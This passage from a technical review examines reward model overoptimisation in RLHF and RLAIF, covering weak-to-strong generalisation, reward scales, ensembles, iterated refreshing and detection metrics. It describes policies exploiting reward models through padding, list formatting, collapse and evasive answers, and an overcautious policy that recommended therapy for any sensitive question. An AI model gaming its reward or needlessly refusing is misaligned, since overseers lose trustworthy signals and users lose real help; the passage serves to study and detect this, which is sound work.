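When the strong model was far more capable than its supervisor, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, so memorising repeated examples can't explain the fall. The strong model appeared to be learning the supervisor's mistakes. When the two models were closer in capability, accuracy usually kept rising. The researchers caution that their peak accuracies may be slightly too high because the measurements were noisy. This is selection bias again, which even correct labels don't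 prevent when the test set is small.

Weak labels are a poor guide to when to stop training. Suppose the supervisor answers about 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that is always right would agree with the supervisor on about 85% of held-out questions, while a student that copies the supervisor exactly would agree on all of them but be right on only about 85%. Choosing by agreement would therefore favour the copy. In practice, stopping by weak labels still recovered about 5 points more of the gap on the language tasks than training to the end.

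*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyses how a strong student can correct its weak supervisor and later lose the ability. In its model, each example contains random noise and two signals of its true label. Each signal is either easy or hard to learn, and the supervisor can use only easy ones. It labels an example correctly if at least one signal is easy and guesses if both are hard. Examples with one signal of each kind therefore get correct labels, and the student can learn the hard signal from them.

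The researchers prove that, with abundant data, the strong model passes through a stage where it gives the true label for every training example, including those the weak model mislabelled. In a simulation with 20,000 examples and a weak model that was 85.1% accurate, the strong model became almost perfect on new examples while agreeing with the weak labels only about as often as those labels were correct. With further training, its agreement with the weak labels rose and its true accuracy fell. The researchers observed this decline but did not prove that it must happen. They suggest that once the strong model has fitted the correctly labelled examples, the mislabelled ones have more influence on each update, so training gradually undoes what the model has learned.

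The results were different with less data. The strong model fitted the weak labels completely with both 2,000 and 75 examples, but it ended up more accurate than the weak model only with 2,000. Early stopping was therefore not strictly necessary when data was scarce. Oh and colleagues contrast this with an analysis by Medvedev and colleagues, also from 2025, in which early stopping is essential because the strong model learns from the entire distribution of weakly labelled examples.

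A test on modified images of handwritten digits gave some support to the theory. With 500 examples, the strong model was 1.4 points less accurate than its supervisor after full training. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 examples and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. But results varied by one to four points between repeated runs, so the shrinking advantage could be due to chance.

If the theory holds for language models, collecting more preference labels from the same weak source could make the stopping point matter more. However, the networks in the theory have only one or two layers and learn simple classification tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* uses real language models but leaves out the reinforcement learning step, so its results apply to training a reward model, not to training a policy against one. The paper also suggests that future models may imitate human mistakes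 more easily than its models imitated those of weaker models, because so much of the training data is human text. Overfitting to human labels could then be worse than in its experiments.

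## Comparing RLHF and RLAIF when each is tuned on its own reward

A researcher who wants to know whether human or AI feedback produces the better policy has to tune each method by picking one policy from its runs, then compare the two chosen policies. The researcher can use each method's own reward model for tuning, with all the errors described so far, but can't use the resulting scores to compare the two policies, because the scores come from different reward models.

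### The case for the rule

A comparison is unfair if one method's settings are chosen with better information than the other's. Suppose a researcher uses human ratings to decide when to stop RLHF training, but an AI judge's scores to decide when to stop RLAIF training. If people then prefer the RLHF policy, the reason could be the training feedback or the ratings used to choose the stopping point. Tuning both methods with one trusted evaluator removes this problem but may still favour one of them, as it did in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A method that overoptimises badly benefits most from a trusted evaluator because its training can be stopped before performance declines.

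If the researcher tunes each method on its own reward, neither gets help from a stronger evaluator. The comparison then covers the whole procedure that a developer without a trusted evaluator would follow, including any tuning mistakes, which is what such a developer needs to know. It is less useful for determining which kind of feedback carries more information about quality, because a badly chosen stopping point can make good feedback look poor.

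*Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) gives an unusually explicit version of the rule, though not for language models. For each of the five methods in its biological experiments, the researchers discarded any combination of settings whose reward dropped abruptly or kept falling, then picked the best of those whose reward rose stably across three random seeds. They then trained two more seeds with the chosen settings, which gives some protection against choosing settings that did well by chance. Unlike RLHF and RLAIF, however, the five methods shared a target reward.

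### Why the two scores are not comparable

Liu and colleagues describe RLAIF as replacing the probability that a person prefers a response with the probability that an AI does. Each reward model fits its own labeller's probabilities, which stay the same if a constant is added to all the scores. The constant can differ between prompts because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the starting model's average score on the same prompts removes it.

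The scale is harder to remove because it depends on how consistent the labeller was. If the labeller prefers A to B with probability p, a reward model that fits perfectly scores A higher than B by log(p / (1 − p)). Suppose human labellers pick the better of two responses 70% of the time, and an AI labeller picks it 95% of the time. The score gap is 0.85 with the human labels and 2.94 with the AI labels, so a policy that switches from the worse response to the better one gains about 3.5 times as much learned reward under RLAIF for the same improvement.

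A labeller can be consistent without being accurate. One that always picks the longer response is perfectly consistent, and fitting its labels keeps widening the reward gaps until training stops. Human labels are less consistent partly because they come from many people with different tastes. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate that labellers agreed on 73% to 77% of the summary comparisons in their dataset. The size of the gap also depends on the label format. A reward model fits a soft label of 0.6 to 0.4 with a gap of only 0.41, but a label that records only the winner pushes the gap as wide as the model can make it.

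The reward scale also affects how far a policy moves at a given β. If the two responses are equally likely at the start and β is 1, the ideal RLHF policy gives the better one 70% of the time and the ideal RLAIF policy 95%.

### Scoring each policy with both reward models

A developer can learn more from the two reward models by scoring both policies with each of them. In the South African example, the human-feedback reward model scores the name alone 1, the name with advice 2 and the evasive answer 3, while a careful reader would score them 1, 2 and 0. Suppose an AI-feedback reward model rewards brevity and scores the three answers 4, 2 and 0. With β at 0.5 for both methods, the ideal policies score as follows.

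| Policy | Human-feedback reward model | AI-feedback reward model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 1.99 | 2.03 |
| RLAIF | 1.01 | 3.98 |

When each method is tuned on its own reward, RLHF scores 1.99 and RLAIF scores 3.98, but comparing these two scores is meaningless. Scores within a column are comparable because they share a scale and the same constants. Each policy wins under its own reward model, which is what it was trained to do, so the result is almost no evidence of quality. The next table adds two other possible AI-feedback reward models and the reader's verdict. Each cell gives the RLHF policy's average first and the RLAIF policy's second.

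| AI-feedback scores for the three responses | Human-feedback reward model | AI-feedback reward model | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 (prefers brevity) | 1.99 / 1.01 | 2.03 / 3.98 | 1.58 / 1.01 |
| 2, 4, 0 (agrees with the reader) | 1.99 / 1.97 | 3.16 / 3.95 | 1.58 / 1.97 |
| 2, 4, 6 (also overrates evasion) | 1.99 / 2.56 | 3.97 / 5.13 | 1.58 / 0.84 |

In the top two rows, each policy scores higher under its own reward model, but the reader prefers RLHF in one row and RLAIF in the other. In the bottom row, the RLAIF policy scores higher under both models but is much worse. The AI-feedback model in that row has the same error as the human-feedback model on twice the scale, so with the same β the RLAIF policy drifts 2.31 nats from the starting model, compared with 0.58 for the RLHF policy.

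Extra drift is a general explanation for a win under both models. The ideal RLHF policy has the highest possible value of human-feedback reward minus β times KL divergence. Writing K for each policy's KL divergence, an RLAIF policy can therefore beat it on human-feedback reward by at most

β × ( K of the RLAIF policy − K of the RLHF policy ).

If the RLAIF policy wins without drifting further, RLHF training must have fallen short of its optimum, perhaps because its reward model's scores varied too little for the policy to learn quickly. The developer should therefore check drift first, then try to train the losing method better. If the same policy still wins at equal drift, that is a reason to keep it, because it scores higher even on the reward model used to train the other policy. This reason is weaker if the two reward models are likely to share mistakes.

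If the RLHF and RLAIF policies each score higher than the other under their own reward model, a few trusted judgements would help more than further scoring with those models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compares two reward models by finding the pairs of responses on which their preferences differ most and asking a trusted judge about only those pairs. To use this method for RLHF and RLAIF, the developer would first have to put the two models' scores on a common scale. Otherwise, the model with the larger scale would largely determine which pairs are chosen.

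### How an equal rule can still favour one method

Choosing settings by learned reward tends to select weak penalties and late checkpoints for both methods, which harms a method more if its true quality peaks early. Suppose the gold reward follows Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with coefficients of 1 and 0.5 for RLHF, as in the earlier worked curve, and 1.3 and 0.75 for RLAIF. The RLAIF policy improves faster at first, but its reward model is easier to exploit.

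| Method | Gold reward at its peak | Gold reward at 25 nats |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 1.36 | 0.98 |
| RLAIF | 1.56 | 0.46 |

With perfect stopping, RLAIF performs better. RLHF performs better if the longest runs reach 25 nats and selecting by learned reward means taking the last checkpoint of each. A developer who has to tune by learned reward should therefore choose RLHF here, but this doesn't show that the AI feedback was less informative. The example also works with the two methods swapped.

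The number of runs also affects the comparison, because picking from more runs gives a better policy on average when quality and error are independent. A method could easily look better just because it had more runs. The simplest remedy is to give both methods the same number. But AI labels are much cheaper than human ones, so a developer with a fixed budget might be able to afford more RLAIF runs. Researchers should state whether they matched runs or spending, since the two comparisons measure different things.

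Kenton and colleagues' work shows how hard a fair comparison is. When they compared debate with ordinary RLAIF, the baseline runs differed only in random seed, while the debate runs differed in the critic's word limit or prompt. They pooled the results for each method, so the debate figure reflects all of its runs instead of the luckiest one. However, debate's lower learning rate may have delayed its decline regardless of the critic. Running the baseline at that rate would help to separate the effects of the learning rate and the critic. In a side experiment where the judge compared pairs of solutions, they did equalise the number of judgements, by giving the baseline seven votes per solution instead of eight.

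### When the labeller and the final judge share errors

When RLHF and RLAIF are each tuned on their own reward model, a separate judge has to make the final comparison, and for RLAIF that judge may not be very independent. The AI labeller's mistakes pass into the reward model and then into the policy. If the final judge is the same model as the labeller, or one with similar biases, it will count those mistakes as improvements. Suppose the RLHF and RLAIF policies each win on 40 of 80 prompts, whether people or the AI judge compare them. On another 20, the RLAIF policy gives padded, confident answers that the AI labeller prefers and people don't. People would prefer the RLAIF policy on 40 of the 100 prompts, and an AI judge with the labeller's biases would prefer it on 60.

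*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a public reward model both to label the training comparisons and to judge the trained policies in its main experiments. To address concerns about this set-up, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano in both roles. Ordinary PPO had a win rate of 57.0%, and the best corrected version had 70.4%. All of these policies learned from the same labeller, so its mistakes don't obviously favour any of them. In a comparison between RLHF and RLAIF, only the RLAIF policy would share the judge's mistakes.

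Human judges can create the opposite bias, in favour of RLHF, because they may share the mistakes of the people who labelled its comparisons. A method's win is more convincing when the judge probably shares its rival's errors.

### Lee and colleagues' comparison

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, from 2023, used human judges to compare the two methods. Lee and colleagues built the policies and reward models for both methods from the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 and used the largest version as the AI labeller. The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations and holding harmless ones. People ranked the responses for summarisation and helpfulness, and marked each response in the harmlessness task as harmless or harmful.

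| Human judgement | RLAIF | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the supervised baseline's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful response preferred to the supervised baseline's | 63% | 64% |
| Response judged harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people chose the RLAIF response 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful conversation, neither significantly different from a tie. Both methods wrote longer summaries than the baseline, averaging 164 and 161 characters against 132. Correcting for length reduced their win rates over the baseline to 59% and 61%, so length explains much of their apparent gain over the baseline but not the tie between them. The harmlessness result is the strongest for RLAIF, because people judged the responses and people had also supplied RLHF's labels. RLAIF still led on harmlessness after the length correction, 91% to 78%.

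The labeller was much larger than the policy, which might explain why AI feedback did so well. When the researchers used one the same size as the policy, people still preferred RLAIF summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. The drop from 71% with the larger labeller was not statistically significant.

The study did not tune each method on its own reward, however. Both methods used the same learning rate, β and number of epochs, even though their reward scales may have differed. The researchers used learned reward only to shortlist checkpoints, then made the final choice using a language model's verdicts and their own reading. The appendix describes that language model only as "an off-the-shelf LLM", a term the paper also uses for its labellers. If the model resembled the labeller, it would have missed the errors that the RLAIF policy had learned from the labeller, so this step probably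 helped RLHF more.

RLAIF also had help from human labels, because the researchers chose the labelling prompt for each task whose labels best matched human preferences on 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons. For summaries, agreement ranged from 69.8% to 78.0% depending on the prompt. A developer with no human labels could not have chosen a prompt this way. The study is good evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback when both methods get some outside help with tuning, but it provides little evidence about how they compare without that help.

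Comparing the methods by their reward models' preference accuracy would have given the wrong result. On held-out human preferences, the RLHF reward models were more accurate in all three tasks (for example, 76.0% versus 67.8% for helpful conversation), but RLAIF tied with RLHF on two tasks and won on the third. Similarly, of two AI-feedback reward models for summaries, the more accurate one (77.9% versus 74.2%) led to a worse policy.

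### A weak AI labeller against human labels

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a far less capable labeller. They trained a model with only 125 million parameters on half of a public set of human comparisons, then used it to label the other half. They used DPO to train one copy of each larger policy on these AI labels and another on the original human labels for the same responses. A separate reward model served as the gold reward and scored the results.

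| Policy size (parameters) | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| 2.7 billion | 5.59 | 5.39 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.65 | 6.19 |
| 13 billion | 6.91 | 6.69 |

The labeller had learned from human comparisons, so the experiment tests whether a small model can extend human feedback to new pairs. Its labels matched the human ones only 60.6% of the time, but the mismatches were not random. When the researchers reversed the same share of human labels at random, the smallest policy scored only 3.91. The labeller seems to have disagreed with people mostly on pairs with no clear winner. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 to judge each pair in a sample ten times and recorded how often it gave its more common answer. That share averaged 0.84 where the labeller and people agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed. Ten coin flips would average 0.62, so GPT-4's answers on the disputed pairs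 were close to random.

The study used the same fixed settings for both kinds of label, then checked the effect of β on the smallest policy.

| β | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.81 | 4.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.84 | 4.63 |
| 0.2 | 4.56 | 4.17 |
| 0.3 | 4.55 | 4.08 |
| 0.5 | 4.44 | 4.04 |

Policies trained on AI labels did better than those trained on human labels at every β, and choosing the weakest penalty would have reduced performance only slightly with either kind of label. But the policy trained on human labels at β = 0.1 did better than the one trained on AI labels at β = 0.2, so a tuning rule that selected different values for the two could reverse the result.

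The advantage is also uncertain. Over five other random divisions of the data, the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the runs were independent, the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.23, so it could be due to chance. GPT-4 judged the two kinds of policy about equal on 100 prompts, and no people judged the results. The difference also depended on the gold reward model. For the smallest policy, the difference in favour of AI labels was 0.21 with the main gold model, 0.96 with another and −0.01 with a third. The models' different scales explain part of that variation, but not the change of sign.

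## Checks that need no trusted labels

A developer without a trusted evaluator can still base checks on the preference comparisons, the policy's responses and the reward model's internal workings. These checks can be more independent than using the reward model to score responses to new prompts. Most of them catch errors specific to one reward model but miss errors that any reward model would learn from the labels.

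### A second reward model used only for selection

The developer can split the comparisons in half and train a reward model on each half. The first model supplies the reward during policy training, and the developer uses the second only to choose the run and checkpoint with the highest score.

Each model's error has a part that both models share and a part of its own:

training score = quality + shared error + first model's own error

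selection score = quality + shared error + second model's own error

Training against the first reward model pushes the policy to exploit both that model's own error and the error it shares with the second model. It doesn't push the policy to exploit the second model's own error, which should stay near zero on average. Suppose a checkpoint has gained 0.8 in quality, 0.7 in shared error and 0.5 in the first model's own error. If the models use the same scale, the first scores the gain at 2.0 and the second at 1.5. The difference reveals the first model's own error but not the shared error. If a policy exploited only shared errors, the two models' scores would match.

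In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other. They then trained policies against the train model and scored them with the test model, using seven model sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The two scores were close until about 150,000 training samples, after which the test score was lower. Larger reward models were harder to exploit, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter models. A gap between the train and test scores shows that exploitation has begun, but it doesn't mark the best stopping point, because the test score can keep rising after the gap opens.

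The researchers call these experiments inconclusive because the two models "may exhibit correlated robustness failures". Crowdworkers who compared snapshots of later policies found large improvements, but not the ones the reward models' scores predicted.

The *SuperHF* paper by Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) provides a clearer case of shared error. Their method replaces PPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the sampled response the reward model scores highest, plus a KL penalty. They trained two reward models on separate halves of the prompts and used the second to score policies on 1,000 new prompts. The two models tended to give the same response similar scores.

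Two of their runs differed only in the KL penalty. The run without a penalty collapsed and gave very similar responses to different prompts, yet it had the highest score from the second reward model. The run with a penalty coefficient of 0.35 scored slightly lower and kept almost all of the starting model's variety. A developer using the second reward model to select a run would have chosen the collapsed one.

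The second model's scores also conflicted with GPT-4's judgments. A policy trained with PPO from an instruction-tuned model improved greatly on the second model's score, but did poorly when GPT-4 compared pairs of responses from eight models. GPT-4's judgments were not entirely reliable either, since its preferences among three of the models were circular.

### What makes a second model independent

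Separate data may not be enough if both reward models start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this by pretraining five T5 models at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times on the same preference data, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

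On held-out comparisons, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. They disagreed much more about the responses that optimisation selects. On the summarisation and dialogue tasks, two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 responses more than half the time. When one model chose the best response and others scored it, models from the same pretraining run as the first gave higher scores than models from different runs. This gap persisted in larger models. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

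Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the experiment at Anthropic understated exploitation because both of its reward models were pretrained on the same data. A developer who wants a second reward model for selection should start from a different pretrained model where possible. Training it on different labels would also help. Llama 2's developers, for example, trained a general reward model on open-source preference data.

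Another result from Eisenstein and colleagues shows the importance of labels. They evaluated their policies with a larger reward model, trained on the same preference data as the reward models used to train the policies, and with a prompted PaLM 2 model that had not seen that data. The PaLM 2 evaluations revealed more exploitation. The larger reward model was more accurate than the ones used in training, but it had probably learned some of the same mistakes.

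Splitting the data also has a drawback, though perhaps a small one. In the earlier example of Aouad and colleagues' bound, halving the 100,000 comparisons lowers the ceiling on improvement from 3.90 to 3.72. Retraining the reward model on all the data after choosing the settings would produce a new reward model with its own errors, and the chosen stopping point might no longer suit it. It would also use up the independent half, leaving no data to check the final run.

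### Three ways to combine an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores the developer combines into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three formulas. For k reward models with scores r₁ to r_k,

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

worst case = the smallest of r₁, …, r_k

variance-penalised score = mean − c × variance of r₁, …, r_k

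The coefficient c sets how much disagreement counts against a response. The developer applies the formula to each response and then averages the results. For simplicity, suppose all responses from a run receive the same five scores.

| Run | Scores from five models | Mean | Worst case | Variance | Penalised, c = 0.1 | Penalised, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.004 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
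| B | 1.0, 1.5, 2.4, 3.6, 4.0 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 1.344 | 2.37 | 1.83 |

Run B has the higher mean only because two models give it high scores, while run A has the higher worst-case score. The variance-penalised score is higher for B when c is below about 0.37 and higher for A when c is above that, so c is another setting that the developer has to choose.

A suitable c also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling them doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. At c = 0.25, run B ranks higher, at 2.16 to run A's 2.00. If every score were twice as large, run A would rank higher with the same c, at 4.00 to 3.66. Eisenstein and colleagues instead tried subtracting the standard deviation, which avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the scores.

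All three formulas would choose a third run if every model scored it 3.5. The run could be excellent or the models could share a mistake, and the scores would be the same either way.

Taking the worst case across an ensemble can also fail because preference data leave a separate constant undetermined for each prompt, and different models can learn different constants. If one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, its score will always be the minimum, and the ensemble will behave like that one model. The median has a similar problem. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training the reward models with a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison, which pulls all the models' scores towards the same centre.

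### Why two ensemble studies disagree

Coste and colleagues found that ensembles practically eliminated overoptimisation for best-of-n sampling. They combined the scores of five reward models using the mean, the worst case or a variance-penalised score, and sampled up to 12,500 responses per prompt, or about 8.4 nats of KL divergence. With exact labels, all three formulas prevented a decline in gold reward and ended about 30% higher than single reward models did on average. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the improvement was about 75%, but only the worst-case and variance-penalised scores still prevented a decline.

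For PPO, the two conservative formulas reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01). A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent it, and a penalty that large removed much of the performance. The researchers picked each method's KL penalty by its final performance, measured with the gold model. Their PPO result therefore shows that a good combination of ensemble and penalty exists, but not that a developer without a gold model would find it.

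Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles help. They used their largest reward models to choose the best of several summaries. A single model's choices beat the starting model's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to the larger reward model they used as a judge. Averaging five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. But in reinforcement learning, quality sometimes fell as the reward score rose, even with ensembles. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles from one pretraining run, and least with ensembles from different runs.

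| Design | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | A gold model, with a quarter of labels flipped in some experiments | People |
| What differs between reward models | The scoring layer's initial values and the order of the data | The fine-tuning seed or the pretraining seed |
| Judge of the policies | The gold model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model trained on the same data, and PaLM 2 |
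| Length of PPO training | Usually 3,000 steps | Roughly until convergence at each KL penalty |

The source of the preferences probably matters most. Random label flips have no consistent direction, so they are unlikely to make all five models overrate the same thing. All five models can learn a consistent bias from the gold model, but the gold model also defines true quality in the experiment, so that bias does not count as an error. People's preferences contain consistent tendencies that a policy can exaggerate, and an outside judge such as PaLM 2 can reveal the exaggeration.

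Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such exaggerations and found several that every reward model in the ensemble rewarded:

- On the dialogue task, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data were in a list format. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's responses were.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long and copied passages twice as long from the post. People had only slightly preferred longer summaries and copying.
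- When the reward models judged whether summaries were factually consistent with a news article, the summaries became short and left out numbers. A vague summary has fewer details to get wrong.

The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for responses that are hard to classify but poorly for responses far from the training data. For example, all five models in an ensemble can learn a slight preference for longer responses and apply it even to absurdly long ones, without ever disagreeing.

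Both papers used ensembles mainly to supply the reward, but a developer without a trusted evaluator needs an ensemble to choose between settings. Once a policy has trained against an ensemble, the ensemble's score is the policy's learned reward. The earlier proof that learned reward favours the weakest KL penalty holds for any fixed scoring rule, including the ensemble's worst-case score, so combining scores conservatively doesn't make the training ensemble an unbiased measure for choosing β. Training against some of the reward models and selecting with the rest would keep part of the ensemble independent.

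Rising variance between the reward models in an ensemble suggests that the policy is exploiting some of them. In Coste and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels, this variance rose about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised the mean score, but only about 20% when it maximised a variance-penalised score with c = 0.1. Steady variance is much weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the models, especially if training penalised the variance directly.

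Running several large reward models takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses a single network with three separate scoring layers, and reports gold rewards similar to those from three full models. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles built from LoRA adapters, small sets of extra trainable weights, resisted exploitation better than ensembles that varied only the scoring layer. The members of these ensembles share most of the network, which saves computation but probably means they share more errors too. Coste and colleagues found little benefit from adding a fifth model to four, which suggests that a developer should make the models more varied before adding more of them.

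### Refreshing the reward model with new comparisons

When a changing policy makes the reward model less accurate, the most direct remedy is to label some of the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model on them. The new labels only need to be about as accurate as the original ones. This corrects errors caused by unfamiliar responses, but not the labellers' own mistakes.

Roughly every week, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare responses from the latest policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. To keep the responses varied, they collected comparisons from several policies at once. The final reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons from the earliest models and 67% accurate on comparisons from the latest policies. Better responses are harder to tell apart, so with each round the labels are likely to become less informative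 about which response is better.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the benefit of repeating RLHF for four rounds, adding comparisons on 1,000 prompts each round. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of the labellers. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed each round, but the gains diminished after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at high KL.

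These diminishing gains roughly match Gao and colleagues' untested calculation that k rounds add a benefit proportional to log k. By that formula, the second round adds 0.69 units, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29. The match is only rough because the calculation splits one long run between several reward models, while the best version of the experiment restarted the policy each round.

The details of refreshing made a large difference:

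- Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size.
- Restarting each round from the original supervised model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from its overoptimisation, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.
- With the smaller reward models, averaging the scores from every round's model was no better than using the latest one. Ensembles improved a lot with the larger reward models, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of pooling all the data.

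A developer could also use the refreshed reward model to check which checkpoint to select. If it ranks an early checkpoint above a late one, and the old model ranks the late one higher, the late checkpoint has probably exploited the old model. This check works best if the new comparisons include responses from both checkpoints. Refreshing is much easier under RLAIF than under RLHF because AI labels are cheap, but an AI labeller that overrates padded answers will do so in every round.

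### Reweighting the old comparisons

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* refreshes the reward model without new labels, by reweighting the original comparisons as described earlier. The formula is

weight = (current probability of A × current probability of B) / (starting probability of A × starting probability of B)

In the South African example, the ideal policy for β = 0.5 is 13.6 times as likely as the starting model to evade, 1.8 times as likely to give the name with advice, and a quarter as likely to give the name alone. A comparison between the name with advice and the evasive answer therefore gets a weight of about 25, while one between the two helpful answers gets about 0.46. If the labellers marked the evasive answer as worse, that judgement will now have much more influence on the retrained reward model. Reweighting cannot help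 if the dataset contains no comparison involving an evasive answer.

In language-model experiments with a gold judge, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning on summarisation and chat. Win rates are against reference responses, and the corrected results come from three rounds of training.

| Policy and task | Ordinary | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
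| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chat | 66.1% | 69.5% |

However, the reweighting may explain only a small part of these gains. Extreme weights make training unstable, so the researchers raised each weight to the power 0.001 and then flattened it further by another method. The power alone reduces the 55-fold difference in the example to 0.4%. Weights for real responses vary far more, because each is a product of probability ratios over many words, but the power still greatly shrinks the differences between them.

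The method also penalises KL divergence from the previous round's policy instead of from the starting model, which lets the policy drift further. In a separate test on summaries, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the reference point for the penalty raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of the gain came from the change in the penalty. Weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method. Each result in this test comes from a single run.

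The method is appealing to a developer without a gold model because it needs no labels, but the developer has to set two weighting parameters and decide how often to retrain. Every weighting the researchers tried beat ordinary PPO, with win rates from 70.0% to 74.4% compared with 64.4%, so a rough guess at the weights might be good enough. Policies were worse when the researchers retrained too often.

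### Length, KL divergence and perplexity

A policy that exploits its reward model often changes in ways a developer can measure without judging the quality of its responses. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, recommend monitoring response length, KL divergence and perplexity during PPO. They found that these metrics indicate training stability better than the reward or the loss does.

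Perplexity measures how predictable a response is to the model. It is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, where a token is a word or part of one. If the model gives every token a probability of 25%, the perplexity is 4, and at 50% it is 2. In a run that collapsed, Zheng and colleagues saw perplexity fall as responses grew longer, which suggests that the model had started writing formulaic responses. Perplexity can also fall when a model learns the correct answer, so a fall isn't always bad.

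Response length is a poor warning sign of exploitation on its own because it rises in most runs. *A Long Way to Go* tried several ways to stop PPO from lengthening responses, such as a stronger KL penalty, a length penalty, and discarding long responses during training. These often reduced the increase substantially, but responses were always longer than the supervised model's. The reward model's score was also always lower than with standard PPO, so a developer choosing by that score would have rejected every attempt. Exploitation also does not always lengthen responses, as the shortened news summaries show.

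Bai and colleagues noticed that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence for much of training, and they hoped that such regularities could help detect unexpected behaviour. A sudden departure from this relationship would be a reason to read some responses. But neither KL divergence nor this relationship shows whether the policy has improved, because the learned reward can keep following the same pattern while true quality falls.

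Two other measurements use data that the developer already has. One compares the policy's scores with the scores of the responses in the preference data. Bai and colleagues found that a policy's harmlessness scores had reached the upper tail of the scores in their data, while its helpfulness scores were still within the usual range. They concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. They had already seen the symptom when reading responses from earlier policies, which recommended therapy or professional help in response to any remotely sensitive question. The comparison needed no new labels and led them to use a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly fixed the problem.

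The other check measures how similar the policy's responses are to one another. Mukobi and colleagues sampled pairs of responses to prompts from the same dataset and averaged the similarity within the pairs, using METEOR, a score developed to compare machine translations with reference translations. This exposed the collapsed run that their second reward model had scored highest. The measure would miss a policy that exploits its reward model in varied ways, and would wrongly flag prompts that call for similar answers.

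All these measurements need a threshold, which the preference data can help to set. In the example of lists, a rise from 8% to 50% shows that the reward model is scoring a kind of response that was uncommon in its training data. But Eisenstein and colleagues identified that feature by hand, and a developer who doesn't know what to count needs a more general way to detect unusual responses.

### Outliers inside the reward model

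*InfoRM*, the 2024 paper whose comparisons of KL penalties appeared earlier, uses the reward model's internal representation to detect unusual responses. Its reward model first converts each prompt and response into a short list of numbers, then computes the score from that list. Training favors lists that keep only the information needed to predict preferences. Differences that don't affect preference, such as minor word choices, should therefore change the list very little.

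The paper's indicator, the Cluster Separation Index, compares the policy with the starting model in four steps:

1. Collect responses from both models to the same prompts and record the vector for each response.
2. Group the policy's vectors into clusters and find the centre of each cluster.
3. Measure the distance from each centre to the nearest vector from the starting model.
4. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

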